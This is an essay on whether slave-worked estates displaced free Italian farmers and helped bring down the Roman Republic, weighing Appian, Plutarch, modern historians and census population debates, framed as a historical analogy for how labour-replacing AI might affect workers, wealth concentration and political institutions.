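# Slave labour, displaced farmers and the fall of the Roman Republic as evidence about AI

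## The last two centuries of the Roman Republic

The Roman Republic was Rome's system of government from about 509 BC, when by tradition the city's leading families expelled the last king, until 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor. Its territory grew from about 10,000 square kilometres in 326 BC to nearly two million in 50 BC, and by then Roman generals had begun to turn their armies on one another. Writers since antiquity have argued that conquest filled Italy with slaves, that the slaves replaced free farmers, and that the farmers' anger and poverty helped bring the Republic down. Historians now dispute much of this. To understand the dispute, readers need to know something about who voted in Rome, who fought for it and who held its land.

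### Magistrates, Senate and assemblies

Rome had written laws but no written constitution. The rules for holding office and conducting public business came from custom, which Romans called *mos maiorum*, "the custom of the ancestors". Each year the citizens elected two consuls, who held the highest office. The consuls commanded the armies and led domestic politics, and either could block the other.

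The Senate was a council of about 300 men, most of them former magistrates, who normally sat for life. The historian Bret Devereaux (2023) writes in *Collections*, his series of essays on the ancient world, that the Senate had no formal powers. It could not pass a law, raise a tax or declare war, but magistrates almost always took its advice. A consul served for one year and then spent the rest of his life among the senators, whose families also had networks of clients, poorer citizens who gave political support in return for legal help and emergency loans.

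Ten tribunes of the plebs also took office each year. Their main job was to block measures, and each could veto the act of any magistrate or a resolution of the Senate. Nobody could lawfully use force against a tribune during his term. He could also propose laws to an assembly of the plebeians, whose votes had bound all citizens since 287 BC. (Plebeian status came by birth, and by this period many plebeian families were rich and powerful.) By custom, though not by law, a tribune sought the Senate's approval before he proposed anything. In a second *Collections* essay of 2023, Devereaux argues that such customs were the main restraint on the office. Tribunes were fairly junior politicians, and for a long time few used their powers against the wishes of their elders.

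Only the assemblies of citizens could pass laws, elect magistrates or declare war, but they could not meet on their own initiative or amend what a magistrate put before them. Citizens voted in person in Rome, on a single day, in blocks that each counted as one vote whatever their size. The assembly that elected the consuls had 193 of these blocks, called centuries, which were divided by wealth. Eighteen belonged to an elite group of cavalrymen and 70 to the richest class of infantry, who together held 88 of the 97 votes needed for a majority. All the citizens with too little property for army service shared one century. Devereaux's *Collections* essay on the assemblies, also from 2023, roughly estimates that in 225 BC a century of the richest infantry class had around 900 men, a century of the lower classes about 2,650 and the last century perhaps 50,000. Voting stopped once there was a majority,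 so the result was often settled before the last century's turn.

Most laws went through other assemblies, in which citizens voted by district, or "tribe". These assemblies were much more equal, but the urban poor had only four of the 35 tribes, and a farmer who lived several days' walk from the city had to make the journey to vote.

Scholars still disagree about whether this system was a democracy. The economist John Matsusaka (2026) classifies the Republic as one because all free male citizens could vote, voters chose every magistrate in competitive elections, and laws needed the people's approval. Devereaux's figures for the voting centuries show how unequal those votes could be. Both descriptions can be true, but the inequality matters to any account of the Republic's fall, because poor citizens could lose only as much power as they had held.

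### Soldiers, allies, land and slaves

Every five years, two officials called censors registered the citizens. Each head of household declared his family and property, which determined where he voted and whether he was liable for military service. Infantrymen had to own a minimum amount of property because they bought their own equipment. The poorest citizens served mainly as rowers in the fleet. The typical recruit was therefore a smallholder (a free farmer who worked a small plot with family labour) or a smallholder's son.

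Under this rule, a man who lost his farm could drop out of the pool of recruits, so a widespread loss of farms would appear in the census as a shortage of soldiers. The same shortage would appear if many farmers hid their property to escape the draft. Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, points out that the census relied on self-reporting, and Roman politicians had no other figures to tell the two cases apart.

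Citizens were also a minority in Italy. Devereaux estimates that in 225 BC there were about a million of them, and perhaps two million people in the communities that Rome called its allies. An allied town kept its own laws and magistrates and paid Rome no tribute, but it had to provide troops, along with their pay, arms and junior officers. These troops made up more than half of the armies Rome deployed in the third and second centuries BC. In another *Collections* essay, from 2023, Devereaux notes that allied soldiers normally received the same share of the booty as Romans, and he borrows the historian Tim Cornell's comparison of Rome to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them. But the allies had no vote in Rome, and the Romans did not consult them before going to war.

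Rome often took part of a defeated community's territory as booty, then sold some of it, settled colonists on some and kept the rest as public land (*ager publicus*). According to Plutarch's *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* (1921 translation), the state rented this land to poor citizens for a small sum until the rich offered more and drove them out. By the late second century BC, many large holders' families had held their land for generations. As Devereaux describes, they had borrowed against it, built houses on it and buried their parents in it, and they regarded it as their own. A politician who reclaimed public land for poor citizens would therefore be taking what powerful men considered their private property. He also risked taking land from allies, who used some of it and had no vote on the matter.

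Roman law treated enslaved people as the property of a household, whose head had absolute authority over everyone in it. Cato, a Roman statesman who owned farming estates, advised landowners to sell slaves who had grown old or sickly, and *The Expendables*, an essay on human worth by the economist Nancy Folbre (2026), opens with this advice. An owner could also free a slave, who then became a Roman citizen but could not hold major offices or, usually, serve in the army. Children born after that were free of those limits. The free poor of the city of Rome therefore included former slaves and their descendants as well as any farmers who had lost their land. Devereaux estimates that about 15 to 20 per cent of the population of Roman Italy was enslaved in the third and second centuries BC, though historians disagree on the share.

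### From Hannibal to Augustus

The events that the argument is about run over 174 years.

- 201 BC: Rome wins its second war with Carthage, the North African power whose general Hannibal had invaded Italy.
- 168 BC: Rome defeats the kingdom of Macedon and from then on has no opponent of comparable strength.
- 133 BC: The tribune Tiberius Gracchus carries a law to redistribute public land in small plots; a group of senators and their supporters beat him and some 300 of his followers to death.
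- 123–122 BC: His brother Gaius serves as tribune and takes up the land law among a wide range of other reforms; he too dies in political violence.
- 91–88 BC: Many of the Italian allies rebel. Rome defeats them but extends citizenship to the free population of Italy.
- 88 BC: The consul Sulla marches his legions on Rome itself.
- 82 BC: Sulla wins a civil war, becomes dictator and has his political enemies killed.
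- 49–44 BC: Julius Caesar defeats his rival Pompey in another civil war and becomes dictator for life; senators assassinate him on 15 March 44.
- 31 BC: Caesar's heir Octavian defeats Mark Antony at Actium, off western Greece.
- 27 BC: Octavian takes the name Augustus and rules as the first emperor.

Historians usually date the start of the crisis to 133 BC, as did Plutarch and Appian, the two main ancient sources for these events. Edward Watts, a historian at the University of California San Diego, gives the reason in Smithsonian magazine's *Lessons in the Decline of Democracy From the Ruined Roman Republic*. For most of the previous 300 years, Romans who lost a political fight suffered nothing worse than humiliation. The Republic went on electing consuls and passing laws for another hundred years after 133, through several civil wars, so whatever brought it down either worked slowly or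 combined with later events.

### The displacement thesis

The displacement thesis is the claim that slave-worked estates pushed large numbers of free smallholders off the land in Italy between about 200 and 30 BC. Appian and Plutarch, who both wrote in the second century AD, tell versions of the story. It is usually the middle step of a five-step argument about why the Republic fell.

1. Conquest brings captives and wealth into Italy.
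2. Rich Romans spend the wealth on slaves and on land, and they also take over much of the public land.
3. Smallholders lose their farms. Long military service keeps some of them away from their fields, and richer neighbours buy them out or crowd them out.
4. The dispossessed move to Rome in search of paid work, and later into the armies, where they look to their generals for money and land.
5. The institutions break. Politicians build followings among the poor and threaten their opponents with them, and commanders lead loyal soldiers against the state.

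If any link fails, every later link is weaker. For example, if the estates displaced few farmers, the landless crowds in Rome must have come from somewhere else. They may still have helped to wreck the Republic, but slavery would no longer be the reason.

The two ends of the chain are the best established. Roman armies brought home captives and plunder on an enormous scale, and the Republic gave way to one-man rule. What happened in between is largely reconstruction, and even in 133 BC people had to infer it. Tiberius Gracchus could see landless men in the streets of Rome and a falling number of potential recruits in the census, but he could not tell from either what had happened on the farms. Devereaux reports that scholars in recent decades have mostly concluded that Gracchus misread the evidence. In their view, the population was growing on farms too small to divide, while the great expansion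 of villa estates (large farms that produced for the market, usually under an absentee owner) came mainly in the first century BC and later. If that dating is right, the third link has a timing problem, since estates that spread after 100 BC cannot explain a crisis that began a generation earlier. Devereaux admits that he writes about the Gracchi as a prosecutor would, but he describes this view as common among specialists. He also accepts that slaves surely replaced some free farmers. The extent of that replacement is a question of evidence, and the evidence differs so much from link to link that the sections below examine each one separately.

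People who think about AI cite this case because Roman landowners could buy slaves to replace free workers. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, recalls that Wiener, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared automatic machines with slave labour in this economic sense. Folbre, Barry (2026), in *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”*, and Gupta (2026), in *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire*, have all looked to Rome for guidance about AI. The comparison raises three questions: what happens to workers when owners can buy replacements for them, whether the gains go to a few people, and whether political institutions can survive the change. In the Roman chain, the second and third links bear on the replacement of workers, the first two on the concentration of wealth, and the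 last two on the survival of institutions.

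## The classic account: conquest, slaves and the ruin of small farmers

### Two Greek accounts

The displacement thesis rests mainly on two short passages in Greek. The fuller one, in Appian's *Civil Wars*, begins with the conquered land that Rome had not yet settled, sold or leased. War had devastated this land, and for the time being the Romans let anyone farm it in return for a tenth of the grain and a fifth of the fruit, or a share of their animals. They hoped that the Italian population would grow and supply them with allies. Instead, rich men occupied most of the land and over time stopped worrying that anyone would take it back. They added their neighbours' small farms, "partly by purchase and partly by force", and used slaves to work all of it.

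According to Appian, landholders chose slaves because the army could call free labourers away from the fields but did not enlist slaves. Owners also grew richer from the children their slaves had. Meanwhile, poverty, taxes and military service wore down the free Italians, and when they had a respite they sat idle because the landholders employed slaves.

An old law meant to stop this allowed no one more than 500 iugera of public land (about 125 hectares), limited the animals he could graze there, and required landholders to employ some free men. Most of the rich ignored it, and others pretended to comply by signing land over to relatives. When Tiberius Gracchus revived the limit in 133 BC, he wanted, in Appian's words, "not wealth, but an increase of efficient population". He told the people that slaves were useless in war and disloyal to their masters, and reminded them of the recent slave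 revolt in Sicily. Some of the rich protested that they had paid their neighbours for the land and would now lose both land and money.

The other passage, from Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus*, is shorter. Plutarch says that the rich outbid the poor for public land and, after a law limited how much each person could hold, rented it under false names and later openly under their own. The evicted poor lost their enthusiasm for military service and neglected to bring up children, until Italy was short of free men and full of "gangs of foreign slaves". Plutarch also quotes the best-known speech of the affair, in which Tiberius said that the wild beasts of Italy had their dens, while the men who fought and died for Italy had nothing but air and light.

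Appian and Plutarch agree on the outcome but differ on cause and effect. In Appian, army service helps to ruin free farmers and also gives landowners their reason to buy slaves. Plutarch has the farmers lose their land first and avoid army service afterwards. Modern historians have had to choose between these versions, usually without saying so.

### How much the two texts can prove

Appian and Plutarch both wrote more than two centuries after Tiberius died, and little survives to check them against. Polybius, the best historian of Rome's conquests, wrote in the 140s BC, too early to cover later events, and Devereaux points out that Livy's books on these years survive only as very brief summaries. Historians have therefore asked which sources Appian and Plutarch used.

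Plutarch names one of his sources, a pamphlet by Gaius Gracchus about his brother Tiberius. According to the pamphlet, Tiberius travelled through Etruria, north of Rome, on his way to a war in Spain in 137 BC, and noticed that few people lived there and that imported slaves tilled the soil and tended the flocks. This is the closest thing to an eyewitness report in the surviving evidence, but it is political writing by a man who went on to promote Tiberius's land law, and it describes only what a traveller saw while passing through one region. Tiberius could not tell from seeing slaves in the fields whether the missing farmers had sold up, been thrown out, died or never lived there. What he saw may well have been real but untypical. Alessandro Launaro, in *Something Old, Something New*, counts central and coastal Etruria among the few areas where field survey does not show a general increase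 in farms and villages.

The speeches need similar care. Taken literally, the lines about the wild beasts describe soldiers who owned no land, yet the legions normally recruited men with property. Tiberius may have meant men who had lost their farms while they served, or he may have been exaggerating, as orators do.

Appian presents a different difficulty. Classical scholars long thought him a third-rate writer and searched his books mainly for traces of the lost works behind them, as Jonathan Price (2021) recounts in *The Originality of Appian of Alexandria*. Karl Marx, who read the *Civil Wars* in Greek for recreation, thought it a very valuable book and credited Appian with getting to the material basis of things. Price and other recent scholars see Appian as a thinking historian with a design of his own. That makes his account weaker evidence for the displacement thesis, because he may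 have supplied the neat chain of causes himself, whereas a dull copyist might have passed on an older account more or less intact.

Daniel Gargola argues that Appian largely shaped his history to fit the Gracchan law. In a chapter of de Ligt and Northwood's *People, Land, and Politics* (2008), a collection of papers on the population and farming of Roman Italy, he matches each provision Appian reports with an earlier detail in Appian's story. The law banned the sale of the new plots, and earlier the rich had bought up small farms. It set up a commission to enforce the limit, because the previous law had failed for lack of enforcement. It let landholders keep 500 iugera and something extra for their children, because people had once thought it unjust to take everything. Gargola says the real law had no close precedent, and Appian gave it a history that made it look traditional and necessary.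 He also thinks that Appian and Plutarch drew on the same lost source, although other scholars have denied it. If he is right, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Neither of them invented the complaint. A surviving fragment of Cassius Hemina, a historian active around the middle of the second century BC, mentions people driven off public land. In 131 BC the censor Metellus Macedonicus urged the state to compel citizens to marry so that they would have more children. Sallust, writing in the first century BC, described powerful neighbours who drove soldiers' parents and small children from their homes. Gargola, who collects these cases, concludes that Appian is good evidence for how Romans saw the countryside and much weaker evidence for what was happening there. That seems fair, because Romans of the period believed there was a crisis but could have been wrong about its cause.

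Appian and Plutarch also disagree about the victims. Appian says they were Italians, while Plutarch says they were Roman citizens, who made up only about a third of Italy's free population. Henrik Mouritsen, in another chapter of the 2008 volume, sides with Plutarch. He points out that Appian opens with rich Romans pushing aside poor Italians, but within a few pages has poor Romans claiming land from rich Italians. Mouritsen thinks Appian wanted the Italians in the story from the start because he would later present their revolt in 91 BC as a step towards civil war. Cicero mentions only Roman beneficiaries of the law, and so does the part of a surviving law of 111 BC that deals with the allotments. Richardson (1980), in *The Ownership of Roman Land*, concedes that most scholars take this view, but argues that some puzzles in the tradition disappear if the law included non-Romans too. If the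 complaint concerned only citizens, the Roman census is relevant to it, but the ancient case for displacement then covers only a minority of Italy's farmers.

### Toynbee, Brunt and Hopkins

De Ligt and Northwood write that until recently most historians accepted every step of the account, from conquest to political crisis. Textbooks still teach it. One university reader, for example, introduces Appian's *The Civil Wars* with the statement that small family farms "gave way to enormous estates". Three books gave the account its modern form, and each added something missing from the ancient texts.

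Arnold Toynbee's *Hannibal's Legacy* (1965) traced the start of the small farmers' ruin to Hannibal's invasion of Italy. Hannibal's army had campaigned up and down the peninsula for some fifteen years, and Toynbee emphasised the destruction and the heavy loss of life. In a passage that Launaro quotes, he wrote that the war left a "ruined and uprooted peasantry" too weak to protect its way of life if aristocrats or businessmen saw a profit in replacing it. Rome also confiscated much land from allies who had gone over to Hannibal, which left more public land for the rich to occupy. Toynbee could thus explain why smallholders gave way after 200 BC, although they had lived beside rich neighbours for centuries before that.

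Peter Brunt, in *Italian Manpower* (1971), put less weight on Hannibal and more on the decades of conscription that followed. From the census tallies, he estimated that the free population of Italy fell from about 4.5 million in 225 BC to about 4 million in 28 BC. Launaro points out that towns were growing during the same period, so the free rural population must have fallen by even more than the total. Pre-industrial societies have usually needed 80 to 90 per cent of their people on the land to feed the rest. If free farmers were disappearing while towns grew, somebody else must have been growing the food, and slaves are the obvious candidates.

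This is the strongest argument for the displacement thesis because it does not depend on trusting Appian. However, it assumes that the free population fell. If the census is read as showing growth instead, there was no gap for slaves to fill.

Keith Hopkins's *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978) joined the parts of this account into a circuit that starts with war. Hopkins calculated that between 225 and 23 BC a median of 13 per cent of adult men were in the army at any one time. Ernst Badian, in *Figuring Out Roman Slavery*, an often irritable review of the book, replaced the legions' nominal strength with more realistic numbers, left out the worst emergencies and still arrived at 11 per cent. He therefore accepted Hopkins's conclusion that between a third and a half of all adult men must have served for seven to ten years. As a rough check, 13 per cent of the thirty or so more years a young man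 could expect to live is about four years, and an average of four years per man is the same as eight years each for half of them. Badian called the burden on men with property "almost unimaginable", because for much of the period only they were liable to serve.

Hopkins did not think that military service on this scale was enough by itself to ruin farms. Small farms in comparable societies usually have more workers than they need, so a son could join the army without halting the farm's work. (Nathan Rosenstein later used a similar point to argue against the whole thesis.) In Hopkins's account, the wars ruined small farmers by enriching generals and officials, who put their fortunes into land, and by supplying captives to work it. He estimated that the 600 senators of the late Republic owned enough land to feed 800,000 people at subsistence level. The families who had farmed the land that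 the rich acquired left for Rome and other towns, for colonies or for the provinces. Hopkins also counted army service as a form of emigration.

Badian most admired Hopkins's next step, which was to ask who bought the estates' surplus. As far as Badian knew, nobody had asked this before. The buyers lived in the cities, above all in Rome, which Hopkins guessed had 800,000 to a million inhabitants under Augustus. Many of them were displaced farmers or their children. When the state began to distribute wheat to Roman citizens, they had money left to spend on wine and oil, which the estates produced. Slaves kept Italy's fields in cultivation while citizens were away fighting, so Rome could raise new armies, win new wars and bring back more captives.

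Hopkins estimated that between 80 and 8 BC about half the peasant families of Roman Italy, more than one and a half million people, had to leave their ancestral farms, most of them because of state intervention. Sulla, Caesar's heirs and other commanders confiscated land to settle their veterans on it, so in many cases one smallholder replaced another. Rich buyers with slaves can account for only part of the rest, and these displacements began half a century after Tiberius Gracchus died. The estimate is good evidence that civil war displaced Italian peasants, but very weak evidence about whether slave estates had already done so before 133 BC.

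For that earlier period Hopkins fell back on the ancient story. Badian complains that Hopkins professed to distrust ancient authors and then copied out two full pages of Plutarch, apparently as a sound account of the crisis. Badian also shows that Hopkins was wrong to cite a speech Cato gave in 167 BC as proof that men were holding more than 500 iugera of public land with impunity, since Cato assumed that people obeyed the limit. Some surely broke it, but this correction removes one of the few supposed contemporary proofs that the rich were taking over public land a generation before Tiberius.

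### Inside a villa estate

The idea of the slave-run villa estate comes largely from two Roman handbooks, both called *On Agriculture*. Cato wrote his around 160 BC and Varro published his in 37 BC. Cato describes a vineyard of 100 iugera, or about 25 hectares, with a staff of sixteen: an overseer, a housekeeper, ten labourers, an ox-driver, a donkey-driver, a swineherd and a man to look after the willows, whose shoots were used for ties and basketwork. His olive farm covers 240 iugera but needs only thirteen people. Such a farm grew much of its own food and fodder, and the overseer, himself a slave, ran it between the owner's visits.

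These farms were much smaller than Appian's "vast tracts". Cato's vineyard was a fifth of the 500 iugera that Tiberius's law allowed a single holder. Badian remarks that a man who describes a farm of 25 hectares was not writing for people whose usual farm was ten times that size. A rich man could own several such farms, though. If peasant families held, say, ten iugera each, the vineyard would have covered the land of ten families and used sixteen slaves. An estate of this type could therefore displace free farmers without leaving the land empty. The deserted country in Gaius's pamphlet sounds more like pasture, where a few herdsmen could tend many animals.

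The estates in the handbooks also used free workers. Cato gives model contracts for outsiders to pick and press the olives. Varro advises owners to hire men for heavy jobs such as the vintage and the harvest, and for all work on unhealthy land, presumably because an owner lost the purchase price of any slave who died of fever. An owner who followed this advice needed poor free families nearby, and would have been short of workers at harvest if the estates had driven them all away.

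It is hard to explain why landowners bought slaves, because Hopkins showed that slaves were seldom cheap, and eviction would have left many poor free men looking for work. His answers were that Italy had no real labour market, that gangs of slaves brought economies of scale, that slaves could specialise, and that owning them conferred status. Badian rejects almost all of this. He argues that free men did work for wages and as tenants, and that any farmer could learn to drive oxen or dress vines. Hopkins asserted the economies of scale without proving them, and a field hand whom no visitor saw did little for his owner's standing. Slaves probably worked longer hours, but ancient writers constantly complain that they worked badly, and the owner had to feed them when they were ill or had nothing to do. Free tenants, unlike slaves, could also vote for their landlord.

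Badian himself suggests, as Appian did, that landowners preferred slaves because free workers could be conscripted. This explanation requires tenants as well as owners to have been liable for service, a view that Badian calls heretical. Evidence for free tenants increases rapidly in the first century BC, just when conscription became less of a burden, which supports his view. If he is right, slaves replaced free workers because the state kept conscripting those workers, not because slaves were cheaper or more productive, and landowners had reason to return to free labour once the state conscripted fewer men.

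### Did the slaves work in chains?

Hopkins wrote that Roman authors on farming took "gangs of chained slaves" for granted as the normal workforce. *Men Without Hope* (2011) disputes this by going back to the Latin. Roman law required anyone selling a slave to declare serious defects, and a past punishment in chains counted as one because it lowered the price. A slave who had once been chained was therefore permanently labelled "chained", even when he was not in irons. Pliny the Younger, working out the cost of equipping some tenants around AD 100, told a friend that he never used chained slaves. On this reading, he meant that he did not buy the cheap, disgraced sort. Columella, a farming writer of the first century AD, says that such men often tended vineyards because the work needed clever slaves, who tended to be troublemakers.

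The argument works well for these two authors and less well for Cato. He gives ordinary farmhands a ration of wheat, but the chained men get bread, four pounds in winter and five from the time they start to dig the vines. Ready-made bread suits men who are locked up and cannot cook, and the increase suggests that they did the digging. *Men Without Hope* admits that the usual translation would be hard to question if Cato's were the only text. It reinterprets him using Columella and Pliny, who wrote more than two hundred years later. It also accepts that owners punished slaves with chains and shut them in a farm prison, the *ergastulum*. The safest conclusion is that some slaves on Cato's estate were in chains and that Hopkins was wrong to treat them as the norm. The displacement thesis doesn't depend on the slaves being chained, since an unchained slave could take a farmer's place just as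 well.

Ulrike Roth's *The Female Slave in Roman Agriculture* (2003) disputes the other half of the traditional picture, that the gangs were male. Roth argues that historians have looked only at grain, wine and oil, which they regard as men's work, and have overlooked wool and cloth. She holds that women contributed at least as much as men to the estates, and that many of the slaves lived in families. This would explain Appian's remark about the profit owners drew from slaves' children. It would also mean that estates could replace part of their workforce through births, so historians cannot work out how many slaves lived in Italy simply by counting the captives Roman armies brought home.

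## How many slaves and how many free people lived in Italy

Brunt's case for the displacement thesis depends on Italy's free population having fallen. If it doubled instead, slaves cannot have replaced free farmers across Italy, even if they did so on some estates. Historians have not settled whether it fell or grew, because their estimates of the citizen population differ by a factor of three.

Devereaux considers the Roman census the most reliable of the ancient population reports because the Romans actually counted people, whereas many other ancient totals are guesses or stock numbers that meant little more than "a lot". But no surviving text explains whom the later census totals included.

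### The tallies

Roman writers preserve citizen totals for 25 occasions between the early third century BC and the end of the second. In *Roman population size*, a survey of the dispute, Scheidel (2007) sets aside the few that cannot be reconciled with the totals before and after them. Two of these, 137,108 and 143,704, are far too low, perhaps because copyists garbled the numerals or because officials registered people badly. The totals he keeps average 297,000. The count stayed around 300,000 for most of the second century BC, reached 394,736 in 125/4 BC (a census could run from one year into the next), and then rose steeply.

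| Census | Citizens reported |
|---|---|
| 86/5 BC | 463,000 |
| 70/69 BC | 900,000 or 910,000 |
| 28 BC | 4,063,000 |
| 8 BC | 4,233,000 |
| AD 14 | 4,937,000 |
| AD 47 | 5,984,072 |

The tally rose up to 70/69 BC because Rome had given its Italian allies citizenship after their revolt. The next rise is harder to explain, because the tally grew to about four and a half times its size in some 42 years, or 3.6 per cent a year. *Demografía, esclavos y arrendatarios* (García Mac Gaw, 2017) gives about 0.3 per cent a year as the usual estimate of the maximum for comparable pre-modern societies.

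In 49 BC Rome also extended citizenship to Transpadane Gaul, the part of Italy north of the river Po, but this explains only part of the rise in the census figures. Even on Scheidel's generous assumption that there were 400,000 Roman men in 115/4 BC and four times as many allies and northerners, the total is two million, half the figure in the census of 28 BC. So either the earlier censuses missed a great many people, or Augustus's officials published a total for a different group.

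If the 4,063,000 included women and children, there were about 4 million citizens. If they were only adult men, there were between 12.9 and 13.5 million, because men aged 17 and over would make up 30 to 31.5 per cent of a population where people died as young as Romans did.

### The low count

Karl Julius Beloch proposed the smaller figure in 1886, and Brunt later defended it at length. In their view, the Republic's censuses reported only adult male citizens, while those of Augustus also included women and children. Scheidel's version of this estimate gives 3.9 to 4.2 million citizens in Italy in 28 BC. Including slaves and some free foreigners, he puts Italy's whole population under Augustus at about 5.5 to 6.5 million.

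This reading is attractive because it reconciles the figures for 70/69 BC and 28 BC without any natural growth. If 910,000 men in 70/69 BC were 31 per cent of the citizens, there were about 2.9 million citizens. If the people north of the Po, who were still to be added, made up a quarter of Italy's free population, including them brings the total to 3.9 million, close to the tally of 28 BC.

The calculation works only if four things are true, and nobody can check them. The north must have been thinly settled, and natural growth between 70/69 and 28 BC must have been slight or nil. The allies must have outnumbered Roman citizens by less than two to one early in the first century BC, and the Republic's censuses must have been at least as accurate as Augustus's. The low count's central assumption, that Augustus changed the basis of the count, also has no direct support, because no ancient writer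 mentions the change. Their silence doesn't rule the change out, since he might have copied the practice of provincial censuses and the surviving histories of his reign are poor.

Elio Lo Cascio, the leading modern defender of the high count, objects that the low count leaves too few citizens to have supplied Rome's armies. On Brunt's figures, about half of all adult male citizens were in service in 212 BC, during the war with Hannibal. Scheidel recalculates this as 11.9 per cent of the whole citizen body and admits that the burden is hard to believe. But the Confederacy mobilised about 11 per cent of its free people during the American Civil War, and like Rome it had slaves to keep the farms going. The high count lowers the Roman share to about 6.5 per cent, roughly Prussia's share in 1760 and 1813. Since both levels have precedents, the argument does little to settle which count is right.

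Northern Italy is a more serious problem for the low count. Geoffrey Kron, another defender of the high count, points out that Brunt gives the north about a fifth as many free people as the peninsula, while in early modern times it had about three quarters as many. The low count allows perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 million people in the north in Roman times, compared with estimates of up to 6 or 7 million for AD 1300. Scheidel, who favours the low count, accepts that it fails unless the north was about four times as populous in 1300 as under Augustus.

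The medieval figures are also uncertain. Historians built the total for 1300 from guesses about the size of towns and the share of Italians who lived in them. In the fullest list of medieval Italian cities, 55 out of 199 have a population of exactly 5,000. Still, more reliable totals from later centuries make a much smaller medieval population unlikely.

Luuk de Ligt tried to answer the objection by measuring the walled areas of Roman towns. Those in the north were much smaller than the region's towns at the end of the sixteenth century, which is consistent with a thinly populated countryside. Maiuro (2013), reviewing de Ligt's book *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers*, calls this the first systematic collection of such data for Italy, but is not convinced that the north was so thinly populated. Another historian used the same method for Greece, and estimated twice as many Greeks in Alexander's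 time as de Ligt's estimate of Roman citizens under Augustus. Maiuro suspects that one of the two reconstructions is wrong, though he grants that the groups are hard to compare.

### A low count with growth

In *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers*, De Ligt (2012) accepts the low count, arguing for about six million people in Italy under the early emperors, but rejects Brunt's view that the free population shrank in the Republic's last century.

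De Ligt starts from Polybius, who listed about 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry, including allies, as available to Rome when Gauls invaded in 225 BC. The list includes 325,300 Romans, though the census of 234 BC had found only 270,713. As García Mac Gaw explains, de Ligt thinks that because of the emergency, officials also listed the poorest citizens, whom censors normally made little effort to find. He adds 5 per cent for Roman men they still missed and 540,000 for the allies, and from this total he estimates 2.9 million free people of all ages. He then adds a million inhabitants of the north and 300,000 slaves, which brings the population of Italy to 4.2 million.

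He estimates that the free population grew slowly from that base, while the number of free people in the countryside fell from 3.5 million to 3.1 million. The towns, above all Rome, must therefore have gained more free people than Italy as a whole did.

According to a review of *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers* (2013), de Ligt holds that the rural population grew in the generation after Rome defeated Macedon in 168 BC, when fewer men had to serve in the army. Because land was short, many of the extra people were poor, and more men fell below the property requirement for service. The countryside could therefore supply fewer recruits even as its population grew. If that is right, Tiberius Gracchus could have seen real poverty and a real shortage of eligible soldiers while the number of free farmers was rising, and the fall in the rural population happened in other decades.

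### The high count

The high count is based on reading *civium capita*, the Latin phrase Augustus used for the people in his census, as adult male citizens, which is what it had meant under the Republic. In 1924 Tenney Frank estimated that 3.5 million of the men registered in 28 BC lived in Italy. From this he calculated a free population there of 10 million, and he added 4 million slaves. In 1994 Lo Cascio estimated that there were 13.5 million citizens, 12.25 million of them in Italy.

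On this reading, the sudden jump occurred because the earlier censuses missed 45 per cent or more of the men they were supposed to register. Brunt and Hopkins assumed that they missed 10 to 25 per cent. Lo Cascio argues that so many were missed because citizens had to report to Rome itself until Caesar's time, and fewer made the trip as Rome planted settlements farther away. De Ligt replies that from the third century BC local magistrates were already registering some citizens in self-governing towns and sending the results to Rome. If he is right, the main explanation for such a large undercount fails.

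Polybius's list is also a problem for the high count, because a free population of 4.5 million in 225 BC could not plausibly have tripled by 28 BC. Lo Cascio therefore takes the list to cover only men aged 17 to 45, which raises the 225 BC figure to at least 6 million. Even then, the population would have had to grow by about 0.45 per cent a year for two centuries, 1.5 times the usual maximum, in a period with several civil wars.

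The strongest objection to the high count is the size of the Italian population it implies. The census tally rose by another million between AD 14 and AD 47, and no census catches everyone. Allowing for this, Scheidel gets a peak of 17 to 20 million people in Italy, including 10 to 12 million in the peninsula, which did not have so many again until between the 1840s and the 1880s. Either Italy was more crowded than the rest of the empire, with a quarter of the people on a sixteenth of the land, or the empire had up to 160 million inhabitants, a number those lands reached only in the mid-nineteenth century. Lo Cascio later avoided some of these problems by supposing that Italy's population stopped growing in AD 14. But he and Paolo Malanima credit maize with allowing Italy to feed 18 million people in 1800, and the Romans had no maize.

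The high count could still be right, but only if Roman Italy was exceptional in several ways at once. Scheidel, who admits to having taken sides, calls it the least persuasive option. He also argues that people in a land crowded with poor free workers would have had little reason to buy slaves, but that argument concerns wages more than the census.

### The middle count

Saskia Hin doubts that the Republic's tallies ever covered all adult men. In *Counting Romans* (2007), she suggests that they covered only adult men who were *sui iuris*, or legally independent, and that Augustus's tallies covered all legally independent citizens, including women and children. Under Roman law, a son of any age normally remained under his father's authority until his father died, and the property belonged to the father.

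A list of all adult men would have been odd, because it would have included men too old to fight and left out widows who owned property. Livy sometimes mentions that a tally excluded widows and orphans, which makes sense if the people counted were listed as independent heads of property.

The total depends on how many citizens were independent. Scheidel estimated that Hin's definition would mean about 2.5 citizens for each person registered, or some 10 million in 28 BC. Hin argued that other historical circumstances lowered that ratio and brought the total nearer to the low count. A review of her book *The Demography of Roman Italy* (2014) gives her final figures as 4.95 million people in 225 BC and 6.7 million in 28 BC, or 8.2 million with slaves. Excluding slaves, that is about 1.65 people per registered citizen in 28 BC, and growth of less than 0.2 per cent a year.

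These totals are easier to accept than the lower and higher ones. They imply ordinary population growth, a less empty north, and an Italian population below nineteenth-century levels. But the middle count also assumes a change in the census under Augustus that no source records, and the drop from 10 million to 6.7 million depends on assumptions about families that cannot be confirmed from the tallies. Scheidel finds such compromises worth exploring but warns that a reading's convenient results are not evidence that it is correct.

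### A test with buried coins

Because the meaning of the census is disputed, Turchin and Scheidel (2009), in *Coin hoards speak of population declines in Ancient Rome*, looked for other evidence in buried money. People hide their savings when violence threatens and dig them up afterwards, unless they have died or fled. A period that left many unrecovered hoards was therefore probably one of severe internal war.

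The two researchers used the frequency of coin hoards to measure instability and built a simple model of its effect on population. They fitted it to data from before 100 BC, when the census reported adult men under both the low and the high count. When they entered the hoards of the following century, the model predicted a falling population. They concluded that the vigorous growth implied by the high count was highly implausible.

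The design is ingenious, but the test is less independent than it looks. The model's estimate of how war affects population comes from the census tallies, and war also makes it harder to register people. If the tallies fell during Hannibal's war partly because officials could not reach everyone, the model counts some unregistered people as dead. A defender of the high count already thinks that the early censuses missed nearly half the men, and so has no reason to trust the model.

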